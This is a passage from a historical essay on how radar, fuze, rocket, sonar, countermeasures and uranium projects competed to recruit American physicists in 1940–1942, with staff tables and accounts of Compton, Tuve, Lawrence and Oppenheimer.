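Loomis also recruited from the department he had left. Russell O'Neal earned his doctorate at Illinois in 1941 and stayed on as a physics instructor. He specialized in nuclear physics, but Loomis hired him for radar in the spring of 1942, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal*. At MIT he worked on test equipment and redesigned a radar set to make it easier to use.

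### From thirty physicists to nearly 3,900 people

DuBridge had expected to need 30 or 40 people, and by mid-December 1940 he had about 30 physicists. The first test set, on the roof of an MIT building, picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on January 4, 1941. On February 7 it tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles. In March the staff flew a set in a bomber and detected other aircraft five miles away. Soon afterwards they detected a surfaced submarine at three miles.

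These successes brought in orders, which required more staff. In February the Army asked for fifteen sets for a new night fighter, and the British wanted ten more. The submarine tests revealed a use that the organizers had not made their top priority, and before the end of the summer the Navy had ordered a shipborne version from a manufacturer. The staff also kept thinking of new applications, and DuBridge recalled starting with one kind of radar and ending with about a hundred.

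| Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 | Scientists |
| Mid-December 1940 | About 30 | Physicists |
| March 1944 | 925 | Men with staff ratings, including engineers |
| August 1945 | 1,189 | Scientists and engineers on the staff |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | All employees: the 1,189 staff members, 1,301 other men and 1,407 other women |

The table has no figure for 1941 or 1942, but floor space gives some idea of the early growth. The laboratory started with about 10,000 square feet, had 111,000 by early 1942, and had more than 400,000 at its peak in August 1945. A total of 6,215 people worked there at some time during the war, so roughly 2,300 had left before the peak.

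The later figures count physicists and engineers together, so the number of physicists at the laboratory cannot be worked out from them. Fewer than a third of its employees in 1945 were scientists or engineers. The rest included technicians, mechanics, clerks and many women who assembled electronic circuits.

Physicists were concentrated in the laboratory's senior positions. DuBridge told Aaserud that nearly all the group leaders and division heads were physicists, as were many of the people directly under them. There were thirty or more group leaders. A rival laboratory looking for experienced physicists was therefore interested in a small fraction of the payroll, but these people ran the projects.

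### Why radar came before uranium

In the fall of 1940 a physicist could see what microwave radar was for. The magnetron worked, and the remaining problem was to build a receiver, an antenna and a display around it. The British had watched the North Sea continuously by radar since Easter 1939, and it had just helped them fight the Battle of Britain. One of their radar scientists, E. G. Bowen, joined the MIT laboratory as liaison officer and outlined the specifications for its first airborne set.

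The armed services also wanted radar. Their first suggestions to the NDRC included research on very high radio frequencies and on pulses, and the Army's air force wanted a way to bomb through clouds. DuBridge remembered officers turning down new ideas because no written military requirement existed for them, but the Army asked for its fifteen sets only three months after the laboratory opened.

Uranium research had nothing comparable to offer. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, and the NDRC's leaders were still divided over fission. American scientists also greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Seidel (1992) recounts in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* that they revised their estimate in 1941, after the British MAUD Committee had reached a considerably smaller figure.

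The NDRC quickly funded a large radar laboratory and kept uranium research small because it judged that radar was the project ready for money. In doing so, it was not deciding how to divide the country's nuclear physicists between the two. Alvarez and DuBridge both describe the hiring simply as a search for good people to work on radar.

The recruiters' plans suggest that timing mattered a great deal. In early 1940 Alfred Loomis told Alvarez that his next big project was to raise money for Enrico Fermi to build a nuclear reactor. Alvarez writes that the arrival of the Tizard mission cut this short. If the magnetron had reached America a year later, Loomis, who became radar's chief organizer, might have been busy raising money for uranium research.

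Lawrence's interests also changed with the evidence. In 1941 Oliphant, whose laboratory had produced the magnetron, told him the MAUD Committee's conclusion. Lawrence then pressed Conant and Arthur Compton to speed up the uranium work and converted a cyclotron magnet at Berkeley to separate uranium-235. By then he had spent months sending cyclotron physicists to MIT.

Someone who had weighed the two programs in October 1940 would probably still have put radar first. Britain was under attack from the air, and radar could help within a year or two, while a bomb was years away at best. But that person might also have held back a few specialists in nuclear measurements in case the uranium work grew. The recruiters acted before anyone knew it would grow, so the radar laboratory got many of these specialists too.

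Thirty physicists were a small group, even in a profession with only several hundred research leaders. But the loss of people like Rabi and Bacher hurt later recruiters out of proportion to their number, because these men could have brought their own colleagues and students to another project.

The radar laboratory also had easier negotiations than later laboratories, because in 1940 it usually had to persuade only a physicist and his university. Seidel writes that when Oppenheimer later recruited for Los Alamos, he also had to convince the leaders of other war projects to release people.

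The MIT laboratory could lose people in the same way. Lawrence, its first recruiter, took McMillan away for the underwater sound work at San Diego.

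## Fuzes, rockets, underwater sound and countermeasures as rival employers, 1940–1943

Four fields besides radar built up large staffs before Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943: proximity fuzes, rockets, underwater sound and radar countermeasures. Each needed people who could design and test unfamiliar apparatus, though much of the work suited engineers or chemists as well as physicists.

Conant thought newcomers to a field had an advantage. In a February 1944 letter quoted in Berl's *In Defense of Freedom*, he credited OSRD's important contributions to well-trained scientists and engineers who had not been experts in the fields they entered. He was praising his own organization, though, and underwater sound relied heavily on specialists. Still, if project leaders generally agreed with him, a good nuclear physicist was a candidate for almost any of their laboratories.

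### The proximity fuze at Carnegie and Silver Spring

Merle Tuve's fuze group started in August 1940, two months before the radar laboratory at MIT began recruiting. Tuve, the chief physicist at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in Washington, had given up his research that February to look for a way to help stop Germany. According to Allard, a Navy captain, Gilbert Hoover, told the NDRC in August that the fleet needed a radio fuze for antiaircraft shells. The NDRC gave its first research contract to Bush's own Carnegie Institution, and Tuve became chairman of the new Section T.

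Antiaircraft gunners in 1940 used time fuzes, and small errors could make a shell burst anywhere along a thousand feet of its path. A radio fuze continuously sends out radio waves and picks up their reflections. When the reflected signal is strong enough, an electronic switch explodes the shell. The radio set had to fit into a space about the size of an ice-cream cone and survive being fired from a gun. The shell accelerates at about 20,000 times the force of gravity, so a one-ounce vacuum tube presses on its mounting with a force of 1,250 pounds. The shell spins at up to 475 turns a second.

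Tuve's staff set hearing-aid tubes in wax and dropped them from the roof of the department's cyclotron building onto a concrete driveway. They spun other tubes in centrifuges and fired parts from a homemade gun. The fuze needed people who were good at building electronic apparatus and finding out why it broke. Berl points out that the fuze did not depend on any new physical principle.

The first of these people were nuclear physicists. Lawrence Hafstad and Richard Roberts had worked with Tuve on the department's particle accelerators. Gibson (1976), in *Reflections on the Origin and Early History of the Applied Physics Laboratory*, credits the department with the first American repetition of the German experiment that revealed uranium fission. James Van Allen spent a year and a half there on a nuclear physics fellowship before he switched to fuzes in the spring of 1941. The fuze project therefore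 employed people qualified for uranium research when that research had little money.

Like the radar recruiters, Tuve hired through acquaintances. He had organized an annual meeting in Washington that attracted many leading theoretical physicists, and before the NDRC existed, its founders asked him to help assess candidates to chair its sections. One recruit, Porter, recalled that neither the National Bureau of Standards nor the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics had any war work for him, so he took the civil service examinations. A friend knew Roberts, who spoke to Tuve, and Porter joined Section T a couple of weeks later. The civil service offered him a job about a year after the examinations. Baxter lists freedom from civil service rules among the advantages that helped the fuze project attract technical staff.

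Tuve also used physicists without moving them. He placed contracts with the physics departments at Michigan and Virginia, and from November 1940 a group under J. A. Bearden worked on fuzes in the physics department at Johns Hopkins. A count of Tuve's own staff therefore leaves out many of the physicists who worked for him.

By early 1942 the project had outgrown its quarters. On March 10 Johns Hopkins took over the main contract, and in May the staff moved into a converted garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, which became the Applied Physics Laboratory. The staff grew from fewer than 100 in April 1942 to more than 700 two years later. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) puts the group that Roberts led at 1,000 people but gives no date, and that figure may include people at other institutions.

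Much of this growth came after the staff had shown that the fuze worked, because they also supervised its manufacture. Each fuze had four or five tubes, and one bad tube ruined it. If each tube works 98 percent of the time, all five will work about 90 percent of the time, but only 59 percent if each tube's reliability drops to 90 percent. The project set a standard of 98 percent, and the first tubes from the assembly line fell well short of it.

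Bush worried that so much production work lay outside OSRD's charter. Gibson describes a suggestion in May 1943 to separate the laboratory from production or put it directly under the Navy. Tuve opposed both because he thought development was not finished until the fuze performed well in combat. In November the Navy asked OSRD to leave the arrangement alone. Separating development from production might have freed some physicists in 1943, but OSRD could also have lost control of the fuzes' quality.

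Berl writes that the laboratory had done most of the technical development by the end of 1943. Tuve did not then send his people back to other projects. Some of them were already thinking about missiles that could steer toward an aircraft, and in November 1944 the Navy authorized the laboratory to work on one.

### Bomb and rocket fuzes at the National Bureau of Standards

A second fuze project began at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory for measurement and testing. Alexander Ellett, a physicist from the University of Iowa, came to Washington in November 1940, spent ten days with Tuve's group, and then organized work at the Bureau on fuzes for bombs and rockets. These fuzes did not have to survive being fired from a gun, but the bomb fuzes had to work in the extreme cold of high altitudes.

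Harry Diamond, Wilbur Hinman and Allen Astin were used to making small, light radio sets because they had already built radiosondes at the Bureau. Radiosondes are instruments that weather balloons carry aloft and that send back readings by radio. NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, a history of the Bureau, counts eight people when work began on December 28, 1940, and more than 400 in the last two years of the war, including Army and Navy groups assigned to testing and production.

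The Bureau took staff from its other laboratories as well as from universities and companies. By December 1941, about 90 percent of its employees were doing war research. For many of them, joining the fuze project meant transferring within the Bureau, which did not require a release from an outside employer.

Changes to two fuze projects, acoustic and photoelectric, freed people to work on other fuzes. The Navy and Army ultimately adopted neither type. Acoustic fuzes were meant to detect the roar of an aircraft, but the projectile's own noise interfered, and by early 1941 Astin and Lauriston Taylor had shown that they were impracticable. The two men then joined a Carnegie group developing a photoelectric fuze, which reacted when a target blocked some of the light from the sky. In July 1941 the photoelectric group moved to the Bureau so that Tuve's remaining staff could concentrate on the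 radio fuze for shells.

Manufacturers made almost 400,000 photoelectric fuzes in 1943. The fuze did not work at night, and sunlight could set it off too early. Bell Telephone Laboratories helped find remedies for both faults, but the radio fuze was doing so well that the Bureau suspended the photoelectric project in October. Astin's group later designed parts for the radio bomb fuze.

### Rockets at Caltech

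Charles Lauritsen, a Caltech physicist, had also begun with fuzes. In July 1940 he learned that two American companies were making 20,000 miniature tubes for the British Army, and he correctly guessed that they were for proximity fuzes. In May 1941 he sat in a boat with Tuve and Tolman and listened for radio signals from test shells passing overhead.

Lauritsen turned to rockets after a visit to Britain in the summer of 1941. The NDRC already had a rocket group at Indian Head, Maryland, under C. N. Hickman of Bell Telephone Laboratories. He persuaded the committee to expand the program and became research director of a new section at Caltech.

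A rocket produces very little recoil, so a small boat or an aircraft can fire one without a heavy gun. The hard part was making the powder burn steadily. Rocket powder comes in long sticks called grains, which burn on their exposed surfaces. As a solid stick burns, its surface shrinks and the thrust falls. If the grain is a tube that burns inside and out, the outer circumference shrinks at the same rate as the inner one grows, so the total burning surface along its length stays constant. The thickness of the tube wall determines how long the rocket burns.

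American manufacturers softened the powder with a solvent before shaping it, and Hickman's group had used this method to make sticks seven-eighths of an inch thick. Lauritsen had seen the British squeeze dry powder through heavy presses, which could make far thicker sticks. Caltech built its own presses in a canyon outside Pasadena and by the end of the winter of 1941–42 was making sticks up to three inches thick. This work needed chemists and mechanical engineers as well as physicists.

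Many of the senior physicists were already at Caltech. One was Carl Anderson, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1936 for discovering the positron. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton approached him in 1942 about heading the atomic bomb project at Chicago, with Oppenheimer as his assistant. Anderson declined, citing financial reasons and his lack of administrative experience. He also had an ailing mother to look after. He worked on Caltech's rockets instead.

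Accounts of the offer differ slightly. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The man who was nearly Oppenheimer* describes it as an invitation to lead the project that produced the first atomic bombs, while the contents list of Caltech's interview *Carl Anderson* calls it an offer to head a laboratory. Arthur Compton already led the Chicago project, and Los Alamos did not yet exist, so he was probably offering Anderson the work on designing a bomb. Both projects could use Anderson, but he declined for personal reasons, so Caltech did not have to refuse him a release.

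Caltech could soon have defended such a refusal by pointing to its military deadlines. On August 25, 1942, its staff demonstrated a rocket for bombarding beaches before a landing. The Navy asked for 6,000 rounds and 100 launchers, and Caltech made them in time for the landings in North Africa on November 8. Lauritsen's section then assigned part of its staff entirely to production. That group eventually assembled nearly a million rockets from parts made by 200 subcontractors, while the rest continued with research. Los Alamos later asked for William Fowler, one of the project's physicists.

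### Underwater sound at San Diego and New London

Sonar finds a submarine by sending out a pulse of sound and timing the echo. But layers of water at different temperatures bend the beam, the sea returns false echoes, and ships in 1940 lost contact over the last 200 yards of an attack. A committee advising the Navy concluded in January 1941 that the fleet had good equipment but knew too little about how sound behaves in the ocean.

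On April 10, 1941, the Navy asked the NDRC to take up the problem. Jewett set up one laboratory at San Diego under the University of California and another at New London, Connecticut, under Columbia University. San Diego was supposed to concentrate on fundamental research and New London on finishing new devices, but San Diego spent only about a third of its effort on fundamental studies. The rest went to training, sonar equipment and ways for American submarines to avoid detection.

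These laboratories used specialists in acoustics. San Diego's first director was Vern Knudsen, a physicist at the University of California in Los Angeles who was known for his work in the field. New London's first director came from Electrical Research Products, which supplied sound equipment to film studios, and its second had been chief engineer at Paramount. Both New London directors were unlikely candidates for a uranium laboratory.

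But underwater sound work also drew on nuclear physicists. Edwin McMillan came to San Diego from the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and Franz Kurie, another cyclotron physicist, also worked there. McMillan is the best-known example of a physicist recruited for both radar and underwater sound work, and he later left San Diego too.

Harvard also opened an underwater sound laboratory under F. V. Hunt, with an associate director from the University of Texas. While Bell Telephone Laboratories was developing standards for measuring underwater sound, the Navy asked Bell's associate company, Western Electric, to manufacture sonar. Bell could hardly judge Western Electric's equipment independently, so in May 1942 the work moved to Columbia, adding another employer to the field. R. S. Shankland took leave from the Case School of Applied Science to run the standards work.

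### Countermeasures at Harvard

The Radio Research Laboratory started after the others. In December 1941 the Navy asked the NDRC to develop receivers to detect enemy radar and transmitters to jam it. In July 1942 Frederick Terman moved his group from the MIT Radiation Laboratory to a wing of Harvard's biology building, partly because the Army and Navy did not want radar designers to know much about jamming.

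A jammer can hide an aircraft with little power because the radar echo it has to mask is weak, but it has to transmit continuously over a wide range of frequencies. Engineers could overload a radar tube because it was idle for a long time after each short pulse. The same overload would have ruined a jammer's tube, which ran without a break. The laboratory therefore needed people who understood radio circuits and vacuum tubes.

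Baxter gives figures for the staff at several dates.

| Date | All staff | Technically trained |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942 | 110 | 60 |
| October 1942 | 205 | 78 |
| About September 1943 | 475 | – |
| August 1944 | 810 | 212 |

Total employment grew more than sevenfold, while the technical staff grew about three and a half times. The technically trained share of employees fell from more than half in July 1942 to only about a quarter by August 1944. A count of all employees would greatly exaggerate how many scientists the laboratory took from other projects.

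By 1943 Terman had to look well beyond physics departments. He hired a group that had been developing television at the Columbia Broadcasting System, and others from American Telephone and Telegraph. The Army's Signal Corps let him recruit from its pool of technical men, mostly engineers. The laboratory retrained some chemists and biologists as radar technicians. More than half of the technical staff were amateur radio operators.

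Countermeasures also benefited when other projects finished or changed direction. At Westinghouse, David Sloan had been leading the development of a powerful new tube for the NDRC's radar division. The countermeasures division took over the contract and used the tube for jamming. In January 1944 it also took over the Airborne Instruments Laboratory on Long Island, which Columbia ran for the NDRC's submarine warfare division and which had completed its main task for the Navy. The laboratory employed 301 people at its peak, 76 of them technical graduates. About three-quarters of the staff went to work on countermeasures, which saved the division from recruiting them one by one.

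### How the programs held their people

An early start gave a project the best choice of physicists. When the Metallurgical Laboratory opened in January 1942, Tuve had been hiring for seventeen months. Caltech and the underwater sound laboratories had been at work since 1941. Terman's laboratory had powerful military support but started late, and it alone had to turn to television engineers and biologists.

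Military support mattered more once a project had its staff. In a test on January 29, 1942, 52 percent of the fuzes worked, just above the Navy's requirement of 50 percent. The Navy soon committed $80 million to manufacture them, although the research had cost only a little over $1 million. Tuve now had a strong reason to refuse when another laboratory asked him to release physicists, because losing a few could delay factories that the Navy had already agreed to pay for. After the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with shells carrying the fuzes in January 1943, he could also cite results in battle.

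Tuve did not have this advantage at the beginning. Gibson writes that in 1940 the fuze seemed to have about a 10 percent chance of success. Tuve's first recruits therefore joined a project that seemed likely to fail, much as a physicist joining the uranium project would have done.

Officers also worked closely with the civilians. In September 1941, Tuve demanded that experienced officers give his staff constant advice, and a naval officer later supervised the project for Bush. The Navy provided buildings and ships for the San Diego and New London laboratories. Three days after Pearl Harbor, almost three times the usual number of naval officers came to a conference at New London. A scientist there could see that the Navy wanted his work, which was probably a good reason to stay, although he could still leave, as McMillan did.

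When a fuze failed or a task ended, the staff usually moved to a related project under the same sponsor. Astin went from acoustic to photoelectric to radio fuzes, and Tuve's laboratory went from fuzes to missiles. This made good use of what people had learned, but the end of a project did not necessarily free physicists to work on the bomb.

### Joseph Morris and the search for staff

Joseph Morris, the second director of the Office of Scientific Personnel, later worked for two of the laboratories that needed its help. *Biographical Sketches*, a 1951 collection on National Science Board members, lists him as assistant director of the San Diego laboratory and associate director of its training program from 1943 to 1945. In 1945 he became personnel procurement officer at the Applied Physics Laboratory.

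He was an obvious man to hire because few people knew better where American scientists were working and which agencies were looking for them. The Applied Physics Laboratory considered recruiting important enough to give it to someone with a Princeton doctorate who had run a national personnel office.

But Morris's career is weak evidence of how the laboratory found its fuze physicists. The laboratory had employed hundreds of people before he arrived, and by 1945 it was looking for specialists in jet engines and supersonic flight, whom Tuve's old friends in nuclear physics were less likely to know. Morris's titles at San Diego suggest that he spent much of his time there on training.

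### Staff and sources compared

Figures marked with an asterisk in the table include all employees. The table has no staff totals for Caltech, San Diego or New London.

| Program | Start | Largest staff figure | Main sources of physicists and other technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section T, later the Applied Physics Laboratory | August 1940 | Over 700* (spring 1944) | Carnegie's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism; Michigan, Virginia and Johns Hopkins under contract |
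| National Bureau of Standards fuze project | December 1940 | Over 400* (last two years of the war) | The Bureau's own laboratories; universities and companies |
| Caltech rocket project | Second half of 1941 | – | Caltech |
| San Diego underwater sound laboratory | 1941 | – | University of California; acoustics specialists; some cyclotron physicists |
| New London underwater sound laboratory | 1941 | – | Directors from the film-sound industry; Columbia held the contract |
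| Radio Research Laboratory | December 1941 at MIT; July 1942 at Harvard | 810* (August 1944), including 212 technical staff | Electrical engineers; broadcasting and telephone companies; radio amateurs |

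## Gathering the uranium physicists at Chicago, 1942

By December 1941 the radar, fuze and rocket projects had been hiring for months, while small university groups were still doing the uranium research. The Manhattan District's history of the reactor project (1946) lists OSRD contracts at Chicago, Columbia, Princeton, California, Virginia and Cornell, and at two federal laboratories.

The all-out effort Conant announced that month divided the science among three program chiefs. Harold Urey, a Columbia chemist, took most of the methods for separating uranium-235, and Lawrence took the method that used magnets. Arthur Compton took the chain reaction and the physics of the bomb. Plutonium soon became his main task, although Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that Compton received permission to try making it only as an afterthought.

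Compton planned to make plutonium in a reactor, which its builders called a pile because it was a large stack of graphite blocks with uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases one to three new neutrons. The graphite slows these neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other uranium-235 nuclei. Uranium-238, which is 140 times as common, captures some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium. The reaction keeps going only if each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the one before. If 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, the multiplication factor is 1.05.

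By the end of 1941, nobody had built a pile with a multiplication factor of 1 or more. Finding out whether this was possible was a job for nuclear physicists, and almost everyone on the project at the start was a physicist.

### Berkeley, Columbia or Chicago

Lawrence and Urey each had a project on his own campus, but Compton's physicists were spread across the country. According to Atomic Archive, Compton first paid for Enrico Fermi's pile experiments at Columbia and for theoretical work under Eugene Wigner at Princeton and Oppenheimer at Berkeley. He also looked for an industrial laboratory to take over. Norman Hilberry, a New York University physicist who had just become Compton's administrative assistant, says in *Those early days as we remember them* that every suitable one was already full of war work.

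Compton and Lawrence first settled on Berkeley, mainly because nobody could move its giant cyclotron magnets. The Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab* records that East Coast scientists and administrators rejected the idea. On January 24, 1942, Compton chose Chicago, where he was chairman of the physics department. He later said he had gone against 75 percent of his advisers because he felt more confident of finishing the job there.

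The Manhattan District's history attributes the choice of Chicago to its distance from the coasts, its space and housing, and its access to the physicists and chemists of the Midwest. The MIT Radiation Laboratory had already recruited in Illinois and Wisconsin, however, which weakens the last reason. Compton's confidence in his own university probably mattered more.

Leo Szilard, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, was angry that Compton had picked his own university without consulting the steering committee. The choice completely surprised Szilard, Fermi and Wigner. Szilard's papers (1942–1944) include a rough draft of a letter to Compton dated January 27. Szilard wanted the work under one director, even if that meant a move that he thought would greatly delay the Columbia group. He wrote that he would have accepted any other university after a full discussion.

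Compton also worried about how the decision would look. He had been ready to move his family to Berkeley, but few people outside the project knew that. Others would think he was asking Fermi to make a move he refused to make himself. Someone in the Columbia physics department had already asked Szilard whether Chicago was taking the project away from Columbia.

Szilard's practical objection concerned Eger Murphree, who ran engineering and materials from New York. Critics of Berkeley had said that Compton could not work closely with Murphree from California. Chicago was nearer, but Szilard thought this might make matters worse, because the arrangement might work badly there but just well enough for Compton to keep it. At Berkeley it would have failed so obviously that he would have had to change it.

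Szilard suggested that outsiders hear the case and decide within twenty-four hours. He proposed DuBridge and "the two Loomises at MIT". The leaders of the radar laboratory would then have decided where the reactor physicists went, but Szilard evidently did not think of them as rivals.

Compton had already announced the new laboratory in a circular to the project's members on January 26, and he called a meeting for the 28th to plan the move. He argued in the circular that choosing Chicago would spare them a second move once the work succeeded, but several of the physicists moved again before the war ended.

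Fermi, Wigner and Szilard all came to Chicago, although Compton could not order them to. Szilard had decided to do whatever Fermi and Wigner did, so if they had refused, Compton would have lost him as well as Fermi, his leading experimenter, and Wigner, his leading theorist.

### Who moved and who stayed

The Metallurgical Laboratory's name was a cover. The University of Chicago had been trying to set up a real one since 1936, so a wartime metals program surprised nobody on campus. Fermi's move in April finished bringing pile research together at Chicago, according to Atomic Archive, but other uranium work stayed where it was.

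| Group | Where it was | What happened in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi's pile group | Columbia | Moved to Chicago during the spring |
| Group studying how uranium absorbs neutrons | Princeton | Moved to Chicago during the spring |
| Glenn Seaborg's plutonium chemistry | Berkeley | Seaborg moved to Chicago in mid-April |
| Lawrence's magnetic separation | Berkeley | Stayed and expanded; Princeton started a related project |
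| Urey's gaseous diffusion and heavy water research | Columbia | Stayed |
| Centrifuge separation | Virginia and Columbia | Virginia's group stayed; Columbia's work went to a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey |
| Fast-neutron measurements | Several universities | Stayed |

These moves brought together people already working on uranium, so they took few physicists from other war projects. As the laboratory later grew, it needed new people, though many were not physicists.

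| Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | About 40 | Members of Compton's project |
| Early May 1942 | 153 | All staff, including about 75 research associates or assistants and about 20 high-school boys |
| July 1944 | 2,008 | All staff |

Hilberry recalled that chemists joined almost at once and that their numbers grew faster than the engineers'. Medical researchers were at work by July 1942, and metallurgists and chemical engineers arrived in August. A payroll report for the end of June 1944 lists only 715 of 1,872 employees under laboratories and research.

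The American Institute of Physics' list of the laboratory's leading staff and a few assistants in 1942 names 29 people in the physics and theory groups, five of whom worked in Boston, Cambridge or Berkeley. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that Compton needed dozens of physicists that year, not hundreds. Many had to be neutron specialists, and the laboratory could not replace them with radio engineers or amateurs the way Terman replaced physicists at Harvard.

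### Recruiting for a job nobody could describe

On December 20, 1941, Hilberry received a telegram from Compton saying he was needed for an "important war job" and asking him to arrange leave immediately. Hilberry woke his department chairman, Martin Whitaker, early the next morning, got his leave, and was in Compton's office on Monday. He wrote that some of the staff felt they had been shanghaied.

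Hilberry went because he had known Compton for nearly twenty years and had helped run his cosmic ray expeditions. Whitaker soon joined the laboratory too. Compton recruited through friends, as Lawrence and DuBridge had for radar, but he began more than a year later. By then many friends of leading physicists had jobs at MIT, Silver Spring or Pasadena.

Radar recruits learned their laboratory's purpose once they had signed secrecy agreements, but even the uranium project's leading scientists were not told everything about their project. Szilard wrote in a draft that neither he nor Fermi had clearance for the whole uranium program, and that Fermi resented this. Smyth notes that written records of the period often did not mention plutonium or even the bomb.

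A nuclear physicist could probably guess much about the project without being told. Fission had been public knowledge since 1939, and Hilberry thought that scientists everywhere had realized a chain reaction might be possible. But a candidate who guessed correctly also knew that the project might fail, and nobody achieved a chain reaction until December 2, 1942. Once the staff arrived, fear that Germany was ahead motivated them.

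Some people who agreed to help could not come full time. In February 1942 Szilard telegraphed Compton that Furman, a Princeton chemist working on the purity of materials, could get out of only part of his departmental duties. Another telegram recommended a specialist in radioactive chemistry, if Compton could get him away from his present chief. Szilard also complained that the project's priorities for obtaining materials were a mess, and suggested that Hilberry find out how MIT got around these problems.

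In a report of June 13, 1942, Bush, Conant and General Wilhelm Styer warned that the uranium program could not move quickly without interfering with other important war work, because it needed both scientists and scarce materials. They proposed to start with the parts that interfered least and settle the other conflicts later. Smyth records that Roosevelt approved the report. The project therefore had the President's support, but not a general right to take physicists from other laboratories.

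### Fast neutrons at nine universities

A bomb blows itself apart before its neutrons have time to slow down, so its designers needed data on fast neutrons. They had to determine how many neutrons each fission releases, how readily fast neutrons split uranium and plutonium, and which materials would best reflect escaping neutrons back into the explosive.

Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, coordinated this work for Compton until he resigned on May 18, 1942. Compton asked Oppenheimer to replace him. Oppenheimer, a theorist, accepted on condition that he could have an experimental physicist to help him. According to Smith and Weiner's *Robert Oppenheimer* (1980), Compton chose John Manley of Illinois, who had joined the Metallurgical Laboratory in January. Manley doubted that he could communicate with such a learned theorist, but the two worked well together.

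Fast neutrons came from particle accelerators, which few physics departments had. In *Why was Los Alamos needed?*, Seidel quotes Manley's recollection of nine separate contracts with universities that had suitable machines, including Rice, Minnesota, Wisconsin and Purdue. Bush had first hoped to leave physicists at their own institutions for most war research. Doing so here let them start at once on machines they knew, without taking any accelerators apart.

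The trouble began when Manley tried to combine their results. Most of the measurements were of cross-sections, which express how likely a nucleus is to react with a neutron. A physicist counts the reactions, then divides by the number of neutrons that hit the target and by the number of target nuclei per square centimeter:

cross-section = reactions ÷ (neutrons × nuclei per square centimeter)

Suppose that ten billion neutrons hit a thin layer containing 10¹⁸ uranium nuclei per square centimeter and cause 12,000 fissions. The cross-section is then 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters. But if the source produced only eight billion neutrons, the true cross-section is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴, and the laboratory's figure is 20 percent too low. As a rough rule, if all the cross-sections were too low by that much, the calculated amount of uranium needed for a bomb would be nearly twice the true amount.

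The laboratories had not calibrated their neutron sources against one another, so two groups could get different results even if both had counted correctly. They also used different detectors and uranium of different purity, often in microgram quantities. Security rules prohibited telephone calls about the work, and writing up experiments took time. Manley, who had to travel from one laboratory to the next to sort out the discrepancies, concluded that "you just couldn't run a railroad in this fashion."

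Errors in the measured cross-sections could be large. In the fall of 1942, Emilio Segrè and Joseph Kennedy at Berkeley calibrated their apparatus directly, and their values rose by about 40 percent. Oppenheimer traced the change to a constant used in calibration, the ratio between neutron absorption in manganese and in hydrogen. A colleague had given him a value of 26, but the new measurements implied 36, and he could find no support for 26 in the published literature. The corrected results agreed reasonably well with those from other laboratories.

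Oppenheimer first tried to solve the problem by improving communication. On June 10 he wrote to Robert Bacher, a radar physicist who was advising him, that too much work had gone on without detailed consultation. He asked the project directors to report every two weeks and to tell him or Manley at once about anything that might delay them. He also offered to call conferences, especially where several laboratories were doing the same work.

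In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer borrowed theorists for a conference at Berkeley. He wanted Hans Bethe of Cornell, who was spending a month at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and Compton cleared the request with DuBridge. John Van Vleck of Harvard then met Bethe in an empty part of Harvard Yard to persuade him, and sent Oppenheimer a prearranged code message along the lines of "Brush your teeth." The group concluded that a bomb would require a major scientific and technical effort. Smith and Weiner note that every visiting theorist except Van Vleck later joined Los Alamos.

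Laboratories could not calibrate their neutron sources through conferences or progress reports. Plutonium and uranium-233 were also so scarce that in October Oppenheimer was reluctant to send samples to the outlying laboratories, and wanted to compare them at Chicago and Berkeley. Engineers were already designing the production plants, although nobody knew how much explosive material a bomb would need. Smith and Weiner write that the difficulty of getting consistent measurements became an important argument for a central laboratory.

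### Oppenheimer's letter of October 12

Groves visited Berkeley in early October 1942 and discussed a new laboratory with Oppenheimer. They had not chosen a site or decided whether Chicago would run it. On October 12 Oppenheimer wrote to Manley that their plans were modest and that if they changed the number of rooms, they should increase it, perhaps from 38 to 50. He feared that expanding a year later would be much harder.

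The letter then listed eight numbered points about measurements, equipment and staff. One concerned Marshall Holloway, a Cornell physicist who had to choose between the cyclotrons at Rochester and Yale. Oppenheimer preferred Rochester if they could solve the personnel problem there, partly because it was closer to Cornell and Chicago. In the next point he accepted Lawrence Langer of Indiana as a substitute for Pierre Auger, a French physicist at Chicago. He then recommended "absolutely unscrupulous recruiting of anyone we can lay hands on", and predicted that it would benefit them greatly later.

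Oppenheimer did not explain what he meant by "unscrupulous", and in the letter he did not suggest deceiving anyone or ignoring an employer's refusal. In early November he asked Conant to arrange the transfer of several physicists, including two from radar. He mainly advised Manley to recruit people before the new laboratory had a site, because good physicists were becoming harder to find and those he hired could work on the existing measurements while they waited. Langer and Holloway both went to Los Alamos in 1943, and Holloway took his group with him.

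## Los Alamos asks for radar physicists, 1942–1943

In the fall of 1942 Oppenheimer had many physicists measuring fast neutrons, but hardly anyone free to plan the new laboratory. He needed a few senior experimenters to choose equipment, lay out the rooms and run divisions. Nearly everyone with that experience already had a war job, and several of the best were at the MIT Radiation Laboratory.

Edwin McMillan came first. According to Seidel, Compton cabled him at the San Diego underwater sound laboratory on September 14 to invite him to a planning conference in Chicago. After the conference, Lawrence took McMillan aside and told him they would make him director of the new laboratory. McMillan thought he was too junior and doubted that even Lawrence could get him appointed. Compton wrote to John Tate, vice chairman of McMillan's OSRD division, that McMillan was "urgently needed to take charge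 of an important division of our project." On November 6 Oppenheimer told Manley that a telegram from Conant had worked and that McMillan was with them.

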